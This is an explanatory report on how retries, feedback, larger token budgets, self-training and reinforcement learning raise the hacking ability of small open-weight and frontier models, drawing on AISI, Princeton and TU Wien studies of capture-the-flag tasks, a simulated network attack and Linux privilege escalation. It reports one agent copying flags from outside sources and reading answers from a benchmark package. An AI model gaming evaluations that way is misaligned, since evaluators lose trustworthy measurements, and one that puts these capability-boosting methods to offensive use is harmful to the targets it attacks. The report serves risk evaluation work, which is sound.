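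The model that contributed to 26 successes in 30 runs then failed 45 times in a row, but both the tasks and the rules had changed. In the second set, the local model had to return its work in JSON, a strict format for structured data, and an automatic check compared each function's parameters (its named inputs) with those in the original. The unfinished code often marked an unused input with an underscore, as in "_entries". When the local models wrote the function, they sometimes renamed the input "entries". Code that calls the function would normally work with either name, but the check rejected the change.

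After the trials, Jain ran the hidden tests on the 36 outputs that had failed only for this reason, without changing the outputs, and 19 passed. The table combines that result with the outcomes of all 90 delegated runs.

| What happened | Nemotron Cascade 2 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 12 | 0 |
| Code worked, but a check rejected the missing underscore | 7 | 12 |
| Code was faulty, and a check rejected the missing underscore | 6 | 11 |
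| A check rejected other changes to parameters | 0 | 3 |
| Output was not valid JSON | 4 | 13 |
| Opus rejected the code on inspection | 8 | 5 |
| Run timed out, or ended before review | 8 | 1 |

If the check had ignored underscores and Opus had accepted all the working code, Nemotron would have passed 19 of 45 runs and Qwen3-Coder 12 of 45, still fewer than half for both local models. Jain does not count these outputs as successes because Opus never reviewed them.

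The local models had very little feedback. In the second set of trials, each got one attempt, with no test results and no chance to correct an output that failed a check. In the first set, the records mention a retry, but Jain does not describe giving the local model any test results. When Opus worked directly, it ran inside Claude Code, agent software that can run commands and read the results. The trials compare a frontier model that had a feedback loop with small models that had none, so they cannot show how a feedback loop would have affected the small models' performance.

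These results also come from one engineer's private records, which nobody else can check. An AI assistant helped write the tasks and the tests. In the second set, Jain departed from the original plan by replacing 16 runs that a subscription limit had stopped before they began. If those runs are counted as failures, Opus passed 37 of 45 runs and Nemotron passed 8. Nemotron's passes came from only five of the 15 tasks, so the 45 runs provide less information than 45 independent runs would.

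### How much stronger and weaker models gain from carrying on

*LOOPSBENCH* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much further agents get if they can resume work after stopping. Its 112 large tasks are drawn from the histories of real projects, university courses and published research code. Each task has several parts that build on one another, and an agent solves it only if every test for every part passes at the end.

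Agents can run code and tests in both the "without" and "with" columns of the results, so the labels do not refer to feedback from running code. In the "without" column, the work ends when the agent first stops, while in the "with" column the system starts the agent again on what remains, for three rounds by default. Each new session begins with an empty memory but, unlike the fresh starts in Verma's experiment, keeps the work from earlier sessions.

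The table shows tasks solved out of 112, with Claude Code as the agent software for every model.

| Model | Without continuation | With continuation | Tasks gained | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 28 | 9 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 23 | 8 | 53% |
| GLM-5.1 | 15 | 21 | 6 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 21 | 8 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 16 | 6 | 60% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 7 | 11 | 4 | 57% |
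| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 75% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 3 | 5 | 2 | 67% |

The stronger models generally gained more tasks, while the weaker ones gained more relative to their starting scores. Opus's lead over Kimi K2.6 grew from 15 tasks to 21, even though Kimi improved by a larger percentage. The percentages at the bottom of the table are based on very few tasks, so one task more or fewer would have changed Kimi's gain to 100% or 50%. The share of individual tests passed is a steadier measure, and it rose by similar proportions for both models, from 41.2% to 53.1% for Opus and from 21.3% to 28.3% for Kimi. On this evidence, continuation multiplies a model's starting performance by a roughly constant factor, which widens the absolute gap between stronger and weaker models.

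Li and colleagues tested no small open models, so it is uncertain whether the same holds for them. The closest model they tested was Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 72 billion parameters. With Alibaba's own agent software, it passed 10.6% of individual tests without continuation and 13.9% with continuation, but it did not fully solve any task either way. Repeating the full run helped little, even for the best model, Opus 4.7. Three runs, each with continuation, solved 30 tasks between them, compared with 28 for one run.

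### Small models that could run and correct their code

Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, tested eight small open models, with between 8 and 35 billion parameters, on the tedious, time-consuming job of turning raw answers from a long-running British survey into clean tables for research. For each of 20 tasks, an agent wrote an R program, ran it and revised it. The researchers then compared its table, cell by cell, with one that experienced colleagues had prepared. The study included no frontier model for comparison.

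The best model, Gemma 4 31B, fully completed 75% of tasks on average over three runs, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 73%. Qwen3.5-9B completed 53% and Ministral 3 14B completed 38%. These are good results for models of this size on real data, but the instructions spelled out the logic of each task in detail. When the researchers gave brief instructions instead, which are closer to what most people write when they ask for help with everyday work, Gemma 4 31B's completion rate fell to 48%.

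The loop could correct only errors that showed up when the program ran. One program written by Ministral 3 14B recorded "not applicable" answers about income as if they were a real income band. It ran without a warning, and the table looked normal. With correct coding, a simple analysis showed that people in paid work at 19 had incomes £38.60 lower at 32 than everyone else, but with Ministral's table their incomes appeared to be £10.60 higher.

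Nixon and colleagues also found that agents often got stuck on the first bugs in their code when the models' output had little randomness, so they set the randomness fairly high. Jain's second set of trials used the lowest setting. That may not have mattered with a single attempt and no feedback, but it would be a poor choice for a feedback loop.

### Missing ability or a poor fit with the tools

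Small models may fail at coding work because they cannot do it, or because they cannot operate the agent software they run in. In the survey study, Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest model, produced no valid result in any run. Nixon and colleagues read its transcripts and concluded that it failed because it could not reliably write commands in the format the agent software required, not because of its coding.

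Large models have this problem too. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, found that the command for submitting finished work succeeded every time for Qwen3-Coder-30B but 26.5% of the time for the much larger Qwen3-235B. The Qwen Team tested ten models on five command formats. GLM-4.7 always followed one format and never followed another. GPT-5.2 averaged 49%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 93%, probably because the team had trained it on many formats. In a separate comparison, the team found that training on more formats raised scores on SWE-bench Verified even with the same amount of data.

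The choice of agent software can matter as much as the choice of model. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 solved 21 tasks with OpenAI's Codex software and 8 with a minimal open-source agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment by Lewis in which better management of a model's context window raised the number of SWE-bench problems it solved from 43 to 72 out of 169.

Interface problems don't explain all the failures, however. *LoLBench* (2026) traced the failures of 28 coding agents on large software systems and found that unrecovered tool errors accounted for a relatively small share. More often, the agents misunderstood the task, missed related code elsewhere in the system or wrote an incorrect fix. Some of those agents used strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which may make fewer format errors than a small model would. But the survey study found the same pattern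 in small models. Excluding Gemma 4 E4B, the other seven could all operate the tools, but none completed the housing task in any of its three runs.

Some failures are hard to classify. Much of the small models' shortfall in the survey study came from the codes they used for missing answers. When the researchers ignored missing answers, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's completion rate rose from 62% to 88%. The instructions had specified the codes, so these were real errors, but the model had written most of the program correctly. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that models of different sizes may also differ in training and in exposure to particular tools, so comparing them by size does not isolate ability.

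The distinction matters for judging danger because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch to agent software that suits it, loosen a needless check or train it on the right format. A zero caused by formatting, like Gemma 4 E4B's, is therefore weak evidence that the model is incapable. Missing ability is harder to make up for, and it probably accounts for most failures on the more difficult tasks, since plenty of the small models' code was wrong even when its format was acceptable. How much of that code a small model could have repaired with feedback is unknown. Jain has proposed, but not yet run, an experiment that would help answer this, in which a local model whose output fails a check sees the specific error and gets one chance to fix it.

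## The UK AI Security Institute's study of larger test budgets

A longer feedback loop gives any model more chances to find and fix its mistakes, but it brings small models closer to the frontier only if they use those chances at least as well as strong models do. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured what frontier models gain from longer loops in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

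The study's main experiment covered six closed models, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (March 2026), on five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests command-line work, and SWE-bench Pro tests software repair. FrontierMath has hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. HealthBench has medical conversations that an AI grader scores against doctors' criteria, and Humanity's Last Exam has specialist questions from many academic fields. The team also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests, a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and a cyber range called The Last Ones. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can safely run long attacks. These results brought the total to 12 models, only two of which took all seven tests.

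Each run had a limit of between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the test. When an agent's working text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. The agent could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), a sparse form of oracle feedback. Each model made five runs at each task in each condition. Another model ended a run if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. The cybersecurity tests always told the agent whether its answer was correct, so they don't measure how well models do without that feedback.

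### Second chances and longer runs

The table shows average gains in percentage points for the six models. The resubmission columns compare the first submission with everything submitted by the end of the run. The last column compares the usual token budget for each benchmark with the study's limit. In that column, the gain for HealthBench, which gives partial credit, is in points on the benchmark's own scale.

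| Benchmark | Token limit | Resubmission with correctness signal | Resubmission without signal | Larger token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 25.2 | 9.3 | 11.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30 million | 16.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 15.7 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 12.4 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 7.5 | 5.3 | 11.7 |

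Averaged over the two conditions, resubmission added between 6 and 17 points. The correctness signal made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam and a smaller one on SWE-bench Pro. It had no statistically clear effect on whether a model eventually succeeded on the other three benchmarks. A software agent can run its code and see that something is wrong, whereas the models had no tools for the exam questions, so the signal was their only outside evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also had no tools on HealthBench, where the signal helped little.

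The usual limit on SWE-bench Pro is equivalent to up to 16 million tokens. Nearly doubling it added only 0.3 points, whereas allowing resubmission had added 14. The ordinary test therefore gives models a large enough budget on this benchmark but no second try. Models made 90% of the gain from resubmission within three or four submissions, and nearly all the failed runs ended because the agent was repeating itself. On FrontierMath, a tenfold increase in tokens helped more than extra submissions did, but that result comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

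These figures count a run as a success if any submission was right, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one, so the success rate cannot fall as the budget grows. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates dropped on most benchmarks but not on SWE-bench Pro, where models that reached a correct answer tended to keep it.

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test and got less encouraging results. They made five models keep working until they had used a set budget, then graded the final answer. As the budget grew, accuracy often rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Models sometimes failed tasks with a larger budget that they had solved with a smaller one.

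### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that its predecessors could not, because it solves the same tasks more consistently, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. Efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needs. In terms of pass@k, reach is the share of tasks on which *p* is not close to zero, and reliability measures *p* on those tasks.

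The next table shows the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on a task of average difficulty, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
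| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. The researchers conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. One reason may be that long tasks need many tokens whichever model does them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, reports that the tokens needed to solve a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. This is true even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasteful searching does not explain the rise.

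The conclusion fits hacking puzzles less well than the other tests, because the newest models solved them with about a quarter of the tokens that older models used. Newer models also solve harder puzzles, which could distort that comparison, but they still used about 60% fewer tokens on the 27 puzzles that every model solved.

Of the three kinds of progress, efficiency is the easiest for small open models to do without, since someone with their own graphics card can leave an inefficient model running. Retries can make up for poor reliability if the environment can be reset and the verifier is sound. They can do little about reach, which McFadyen and colleagues measured after the full budget and across repeated runs. On Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models extended their reach most on the harder tasks, which a small model is most likely to be unable to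 solve.

### Levelling off on a 32-step attack

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company's network, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. No model finished the attack on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

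McFadyen and colleagues considered a model to have plateaued if, over the last doubling of its token budget, it improved by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Of the five models they compared on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had plateaued at a low number of steps. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.4 were still improving at 100 million tokens. The later version of Mythos Preview had plateaued at an average just below the maximum.

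Sonnet 4.5 behaved like the weak model in the 20-step example that could not do one of the steps. Each step of the attack depends on earlier ones, so the test cannot show whether Sonnet 4.5 could have done the later steps. Some open-weight models stall too. The large open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. These results all come from a single simulated network with no defenders, so where a model stalls may depend on which steps the network's designers included.

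The capture-the-flag tasks have no such chain, and all ten models that attempted them were still improving at 50 million tokens. Older models therefore don't always plateau at a low level, though this seems more likely on a long task where one hard step blocks everything after it.

### Do longer loops favour stronger models?

AISI's time horizons suggest that they do. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget for its capture-the-flag tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models at the frontier, it rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The difference between them grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, and the ratio from 3 to 3.5. (The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task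 in the set took 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026.)

The weaker model still became much more capable in absolute terms. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert three hours. Neither model would have reached that threshold with the small budget, but both would have with the large one, even though the gap between them had grown.

In the same study, however, newer models tended to gain less than older ones from resubmission on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, partly because they were right more often the first time. Newer models also gained less than older ones on all five main benchmarks when the researchers split a fixed budget among ten separate runs instead of using it for one long run. These trends are based on only six models.

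The study also included no small open models, and older frontier models are an imperfect substitute. Opus 4 is weaker than Opus 4.6 because Anthropic built it earlier, whereas a new 9-billion-parameter model benefits from recent training methods but has fewer parameters to store what it learns. Very small models may also have other problems. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters tend to repeat a command they have just seen fail, although the tendency weakens as models get larger.

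Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) test this more directly in *Blind Spots*. They gave two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, 32 fresh attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks, and used GLM-5.2 for comparison.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% |

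The small models gained more from extra attempts, and Tmax-9B's gap with GLM-5.2 shrank from 18 points to 8. However, Tmax-9B went from failing 1.7 times as many tasks as GLM-5.2 with one attempt to failing twice as many. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B with 32 attempts solved about as many tasks as GLM-5.2 did with one.

Those figures assume that someone can tell which attempt worked. When Qwen3.5-9B had to pick the best of its own 32 attempts, it chose a successful one on only 54% of the tasks, far below GLM-5.2's score with a single attempt. When GLM-5.2 picked from the same attempts, it chose a successful one on 65%. Neither model could run tests while choosing, so an agent that could check the finished work might do better. On one task from Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and then failed all 32 times, while GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32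 attempts.

Weaker models also gained more in an experiment on short programs. In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models one chance to repair each of 194 faulty programs written by Qwen3-4B. When the models wrote a diagnosis and plan first, the share of hidden tests their repairs passed rose by 13 points at the weak end of the range and by less than 1 point at the strong end. Giving the models the results of the public tests added at most 3 points for any of them. The experiment allowed only one revision and a plan of up to about 2,000 tokens, so it is weak evidence about budgets of 50 million tokens.

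Weaker models can stop improving on hard problems, even with a perfect verifier. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gave four closed models from OpenAI and Google up to 50 rounds to work on computer-checked proofs. The strongest model solved 87.1% of the hardest group of problems. The other three kept improving on the easier groups but made little or no further progress on the hardest.

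Task difficulty would explain most of this disagreement. Retries bring a weak model closer to a strong one on tasks the weak model occasionally solves, because the strong model has little left to gain there, but only the strong model benefits on tasks the weak one almost never solves. LOOPSBENCH fits the second case, since most models failed its large software projects most of the time and stronger models generally gained more tasks from continuing. Longer loops therefore seem to widen the gap on long, difficult work, but not as a general rule. None of these studies tested a small open model with tens of millions of tokens on a long attack, which is the case that matters most here.

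### Capability as a curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability as a curve over computation instead of a score at one budget. They also ask evaluators to state the rules on feedback and resubmission, and to compare models at the same wide range of budgets. Few testers do this. Of 61 published sources on the seven benchmarks, 42 gave no token limit.

AISI had made a similar case for cybersecurity in March 2026, in a joint study with the security company Irregular. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold.

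The same study found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, each doubling would add about 5.4 points, so raising the success rate from 30% to 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens if the trend continued. Extra budget can therefore help a model pass a threshold slightly above its measured score, but the number of tokens needed rises steeply for higher thresholds.

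Rankings can change with the budget even among smaller models. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compared four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on reasoning questions, and their ranking changed as the token limit rose from 64 to 4,096. A developer who tested at only one budget could therefore misidentify its most capable model.

Budgets can also be set in dollars, as in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), where the expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% with $1 per task and 55.2% with $50. Dollar budgets favour small open models, because their users pay only for electricity once they own the hardware. At the speed of the 27B model's firmware runs, 50 million tokens would take a few hours on one gaming card. A fair test of what a malicious user could do with such a model would have to run at least that long.

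If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but it could still rise later. In the study of computer-checked proofs, one curve turned sharply upwards after round 20, and by round 30 the total number of problems solved had more than doubled.

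## The Princeton study of a 32-billion-parameter model on hacking puzzles

The developer of an open-weight model tests it once, but attackers can keep changing the model and its agent software for years. Wei and colleagues, mainly from Princeton University, therefore argue that tests of hacking ability should include the improvements an attacker could make on a small budget and without outside help. In 2025 they ran such a test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which is near the upper size limit for a small open model.

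The researchers did not let the attacker in their study use a stronger model or human expertise, because outside help would make it hard to tell whether the model or the helper had created the risk. Real attackers face no such restriction, so the study may understate what they could achieve.

The model attempted three sets of capture-the-flag tasks. InterCode CTF comes from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. The researchers dropped ten of its 100 tasks, mostly because they relied on websites that no longer worked, and used 54 of the rest for practice and 36 for testing. NYU CTF has 200 tasks from a university competition, and Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions.

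In each attempt, the agent had up to 20 rounds to run commands and read the results. It could also submit a flag, the hidden string that solves the puzzle, and learn whether the flag was correct. Even the baseline therefore had a feedback loop, so the study mainly measures what an attacker gains by adding to that loop.

### Five ways to improve the agent

Wei and colleagues studied five changes that an attacker could make. The attacker can rerun the agent on the same task from the beginning, let each attempt continue for more rounds, or have the model revise its own instructions after a failed attempt. The attacker can also train the model on its own successes at practice tasks, or have it redesign the procedure that the agent follows.

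Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier evaluations, including tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five allowed repeated attempts, up to 30 in Anthropic's case, and two varied the number of rounds. None tested revised instructions, self-training or a redesigned procedure.

### What 8 GPU-hours added

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the 36 test tasks in a single attempt. The researchers then allowed a budget of 8 GPU-hours for the whole set, equivalent to running one Nvidia H100 (a data-centre chip) for eight hours. Renting the chip for that long cost less than $36, or about a dollar per task. The best method raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, from 58% to a little over 81%, or from about 21 tasks to 29.

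Revising the instructions after each failure worked best, but plain retries did almost as well. The table shows the share of test tasks solved within a given number of attempts, calculated from the paper's failure counts. The last column shows what plain retries would have achieved if every attempt at every task had a 58% chance of success.

| Attempts | Plain retries | Retries with revised instructions | Plain retries if all tasks were equally hard |
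|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 55% | 58% |
| 2 | 68% | 69% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 74% | 93% |
| 5 | 75% | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 81% | 81% | over 99.9% |

The first attempt is the same in both conditions because there is no failure to learn from yet, so the difference between 58% and 55% is probably chance. The runs with revised instructions started behind but were two or three points ahead after five attempts. Most of the headline gain came from having more attempts, and only a little came from learning between them. Such learning helped more in *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), where agents that revised their own software after failures beat 16 plain attempts by an average of 13.6 percentage points across four large open-weight models.

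Returns from repeated attempts diminished quickly. In ten attempts, the model solved about as many tasks as it would have in two if all the tasks had been equally hard. It solved many tasks early, and about seven of the 36 were still unsolved after ten attempts.

### Results on the harder puzzles

The model did far worse on the other two sets. This table shows the average number of tasks it solved in one attempt, with different limits on the number of rounds.

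| Set | Tasks | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode CTF (high school) | 36 | 17.3 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| Cybench (professional) | 40 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| NYU CTF (university) | 200 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

With 20 rounds, the model solved about 7% of Cybench and 3% of NYU CTF. A relative gain of 40% would raise those scores only to about 9% and 5%. Repeated attempts improved the results on both sets, but the researchers tried revised instructions, self-training and redesigned procedures only on the high-school tasks, so whether those methods work on harder puzzles is unknown.

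Giving the agent more rounds mostly changed how it failed. On NYU CTF, raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 reduced the number of tasks on which the agent ran out of rounds from 131 to 73, but it solved fewer than two extra tasks because other failures took their place. The number of tasks on which it wrote commands in the wrong format rose from 14 to 61, and the number on which it accumulated more text than the model could take in rose from 13 to 32.

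The agent also got stuck repeating itself. In one attempt, it started in round 5 and continued until the 60-round limit. With a limit of 20 rounds, repetition accounted for about 17% of its failures on NYU CTF.

A model of this size can improve further by learning from larger models. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, trained the newer Qwen3-32B on 486 successful attempts by larger models, some made with hints from human solutions. With one attempt per task, the trained model solved 83.5% of InterCode CTF, but only 17.5% of Cybench and 10.4% of NYU CTF, which are harder. The starting model, agent software and round limit all differed from those in the Princeton study, so training explains only part of the difference between the two studies' results.

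### Resettable and non-resettable targets

Wei and colleagues say hacking suits repeated attempts because success is easy to recognize and can be worth a lot of money. Ransomware alone brings criminals more than $1 billion a year, and companies pay rewards to people who report flaws in their software, so even an expensive search may pay for itself.

But an attacker can retry freely only if the target can be reset. On a live system, an agent can't undo its failed attempts, which may lock accounts, get its address blocked or lead defenders to monitor activity more closely.

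An attacker can still practise on a copy of such a system first, although how well this works depends on how closely the copy matches the original. Wei and colleagues also count a target as resettable if several identical copies of it exist. By that reasoning, an attacker who would accept any one of many similar targets may get extra tries even if each target allows only one.

The study's single-attempt results suggest that an attacker gains much less without retries. One redesigned procedure raised the score on the high-school tasks from 55% to 63%, a gain of 8 points, while the best method with retries gained about 23. The new procedure eliminated badly formatted commands and greatly reduced repetition, although the agent ran out of rounds more often. The improvement seems to reflect a better fit between the model and its tools more than new hacking ability. Allowing more rounds also helped,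 but only up to 40.

The evidence on self-training is inconsistent. Wei and colleagues report that briefly training the model on 33 of its own successes improved its results on the test tasks, regardless of the number of attempts. But in their failure counts, the trained model failed 16.8 of the 36 tasks when given a single attempt, slightly more than the original model's 16.2. They do not explain the discrepancy.

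Longer self-training made the model's attempts less varied. It improved the single-attempt score on the practice tasks but lowered scores when the model had many attempts, and the agent got stuck repeating itself on twice as many test tasks. Retries help only if the attempts differ, so this training can reduce how much an attacker gains from retrying.

None of the three puzzle sets includes a defender who responds to the attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to evaluations, which would also show how much worse agents perform when their failures have consequences.

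### What a recovered flag proves

A correct flag does not always show that the agent carried out an attack. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six recent large models on 240 tasks, including InterCode CTF and Cybench. The records showed a real attack for only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the task set. In other cases the flag was in plain view, or the model remembered or guessed it. Some of these cases still took skill. Human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of the 127 flags that appeared only in its reasoning.

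A tester needs to know how an agent obtained a puzzle's secret, or flag, because solutions to old puzzles are on the internet and the secrets of a real target usually are not. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found that agents built on three closed models solved 14.4% of NYU CTF but only 6.3% of new tasks in live competitions. The live tasks may have been harder. However, when the researchers gave an agent web search on NYU CTF, its score nearly doubled, and they found 63 cases of it copying a flag from an outside source. Once, it installed a software package belonging to the benchmark and read the answer there.

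InterCode CTF came out a year before Qwen2.5-Coder, so memorization may have contributed to both the 58% baseline and the improved score. Wei and colleagues' results do not show how much it contributed.

The baseline also depended on fairly simple agent software. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this can matter on the same benchmark. With a basic agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. With a better agent, it solved 79 in five attempts. In that case, improving the agent helped much more than doubling or tripling the number of attempts. A better agent might likewise have achieved some of the Princeton gain on its first attempt.

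The study supports the argument that a single test with simple software can badly underestimate a model's abilities, but it is much weaker evidence that the 32-billion-parameter model was dangerous. The main result comes from 36 high-school hacking puzzles, and the paper's confidence intervals account for differences between runs but not for the choice of tasks. The study also set no danger threshold and did not test a frontier model with the same budget, so it cannot show whether a small model catches up with one.

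### Where frontier models stand

Frontier models' best scores on these Cybench puzzles rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the tasks that Anthropic ran, in every one of ten trials, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about frontier models. The Princeton model scored far lower in 2025, at 7% on the full set.

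Test conditions still affect the scores of strong models. Milner and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with a limit of $3 per attempt. Their median success rate on Cybench was only 36%. The models and agent software differed from those Anthropic used, so the budget may not explain the whole gap. Still, the 36% alone would give a tester a poor idea of what the best models can do.

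Security companies are now building tests of longer and more realistic attacks. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says existing tests cover only the most basic abilities. He wants new tests to measure how much effort and money an attack takes as well as whether it succeeds.

### Testing a model as an attacker would improve it

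Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes the danger from a model as a bubble around its tested ability. The bubble grows as attackers gain more freedom to modify the model and retry, and a test score is only one point inside it. The developer of an open-weight model needs to know the bubble's size before release.

At a minimum, Wei and colleagues want testers to increase the number of attempts and rounds until scores stop rising, and to show that the scores have levelled off. They also recommend assessing resettable and non-resettable targets separately, because an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts is a serious threat to a target that can be reset but much less of a threat to one that can't. Reporting results at a fixed budget makes methods comparable and suits policy debates about which modified models a law should cover. Some developers now run their own worst-case tests before releasing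 open models.

Even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, because testers cannot try everything that attackers might. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their five changes only begin to cover the possibilities. For example, an attacker might replace their simple self-training with reinforcement learning, which can learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones.

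## A 4-billion-parameter model trained for one security task

Reinforcement learning can do far more for a small model than the brief self-training in the Princeton study did, at least on a narrow task. The strongest published example is *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026), from TU Wien in Vienna. The team trained Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, to carry out privilege escalation on Linux, which means going from an ordinary user account to full control of a machine. Intruders often need to do this after breaking in, and security testers look for the weaknesses that allow it so that the owner can remove them.

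The team published the study in March 2026 and revised it in November with a newly trained model. The new model took full control in 93.3% of its runs, compared with 100% for Claude Opus 4.7.

### The test

The test has 12 scenarios, each a small simulated machine with a deliberate security mistake. The agent starts with an ordinary account and works in rounds, issuing one or more commands in each. Every model made ten runs at each scenario, 120 in total, and each run started on a fresh copy of the machine. A run could last up to 60 rounds, but the main measure is the share of runs that succeeded within 20. The software checked that the agent really had full control, so an agent could not pass just by claiming success.

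To keep the answers out of the training, the researchers trained the model only on machines that weren't in the test. A program generated these machines with varying names, passwords and file locations, and the researchers excluded details specific to the test. They also used generated machines, not the test, to choose between versions of the model. These steps stop the model from memorizing the exact answers, but the test still resembles the training. Ten of the 12 test scenarios involve the same kinds of weakness as the training machines, and the researchers left only one kind out of training entirely.

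The model first learned to imitate successful attempts by a larger open-weight model, then improved through reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

| Model | Where it ran | Success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Local | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Local | 30.8% |
| Qwen3 4B before this training | Local | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Local | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation | Local | 79.2% |
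| Gemma 4 31B | Local | 80.8% |
| Qwen3 4B after reinforcement learning | Local | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Cloud | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Cloud | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cloud | 100% |

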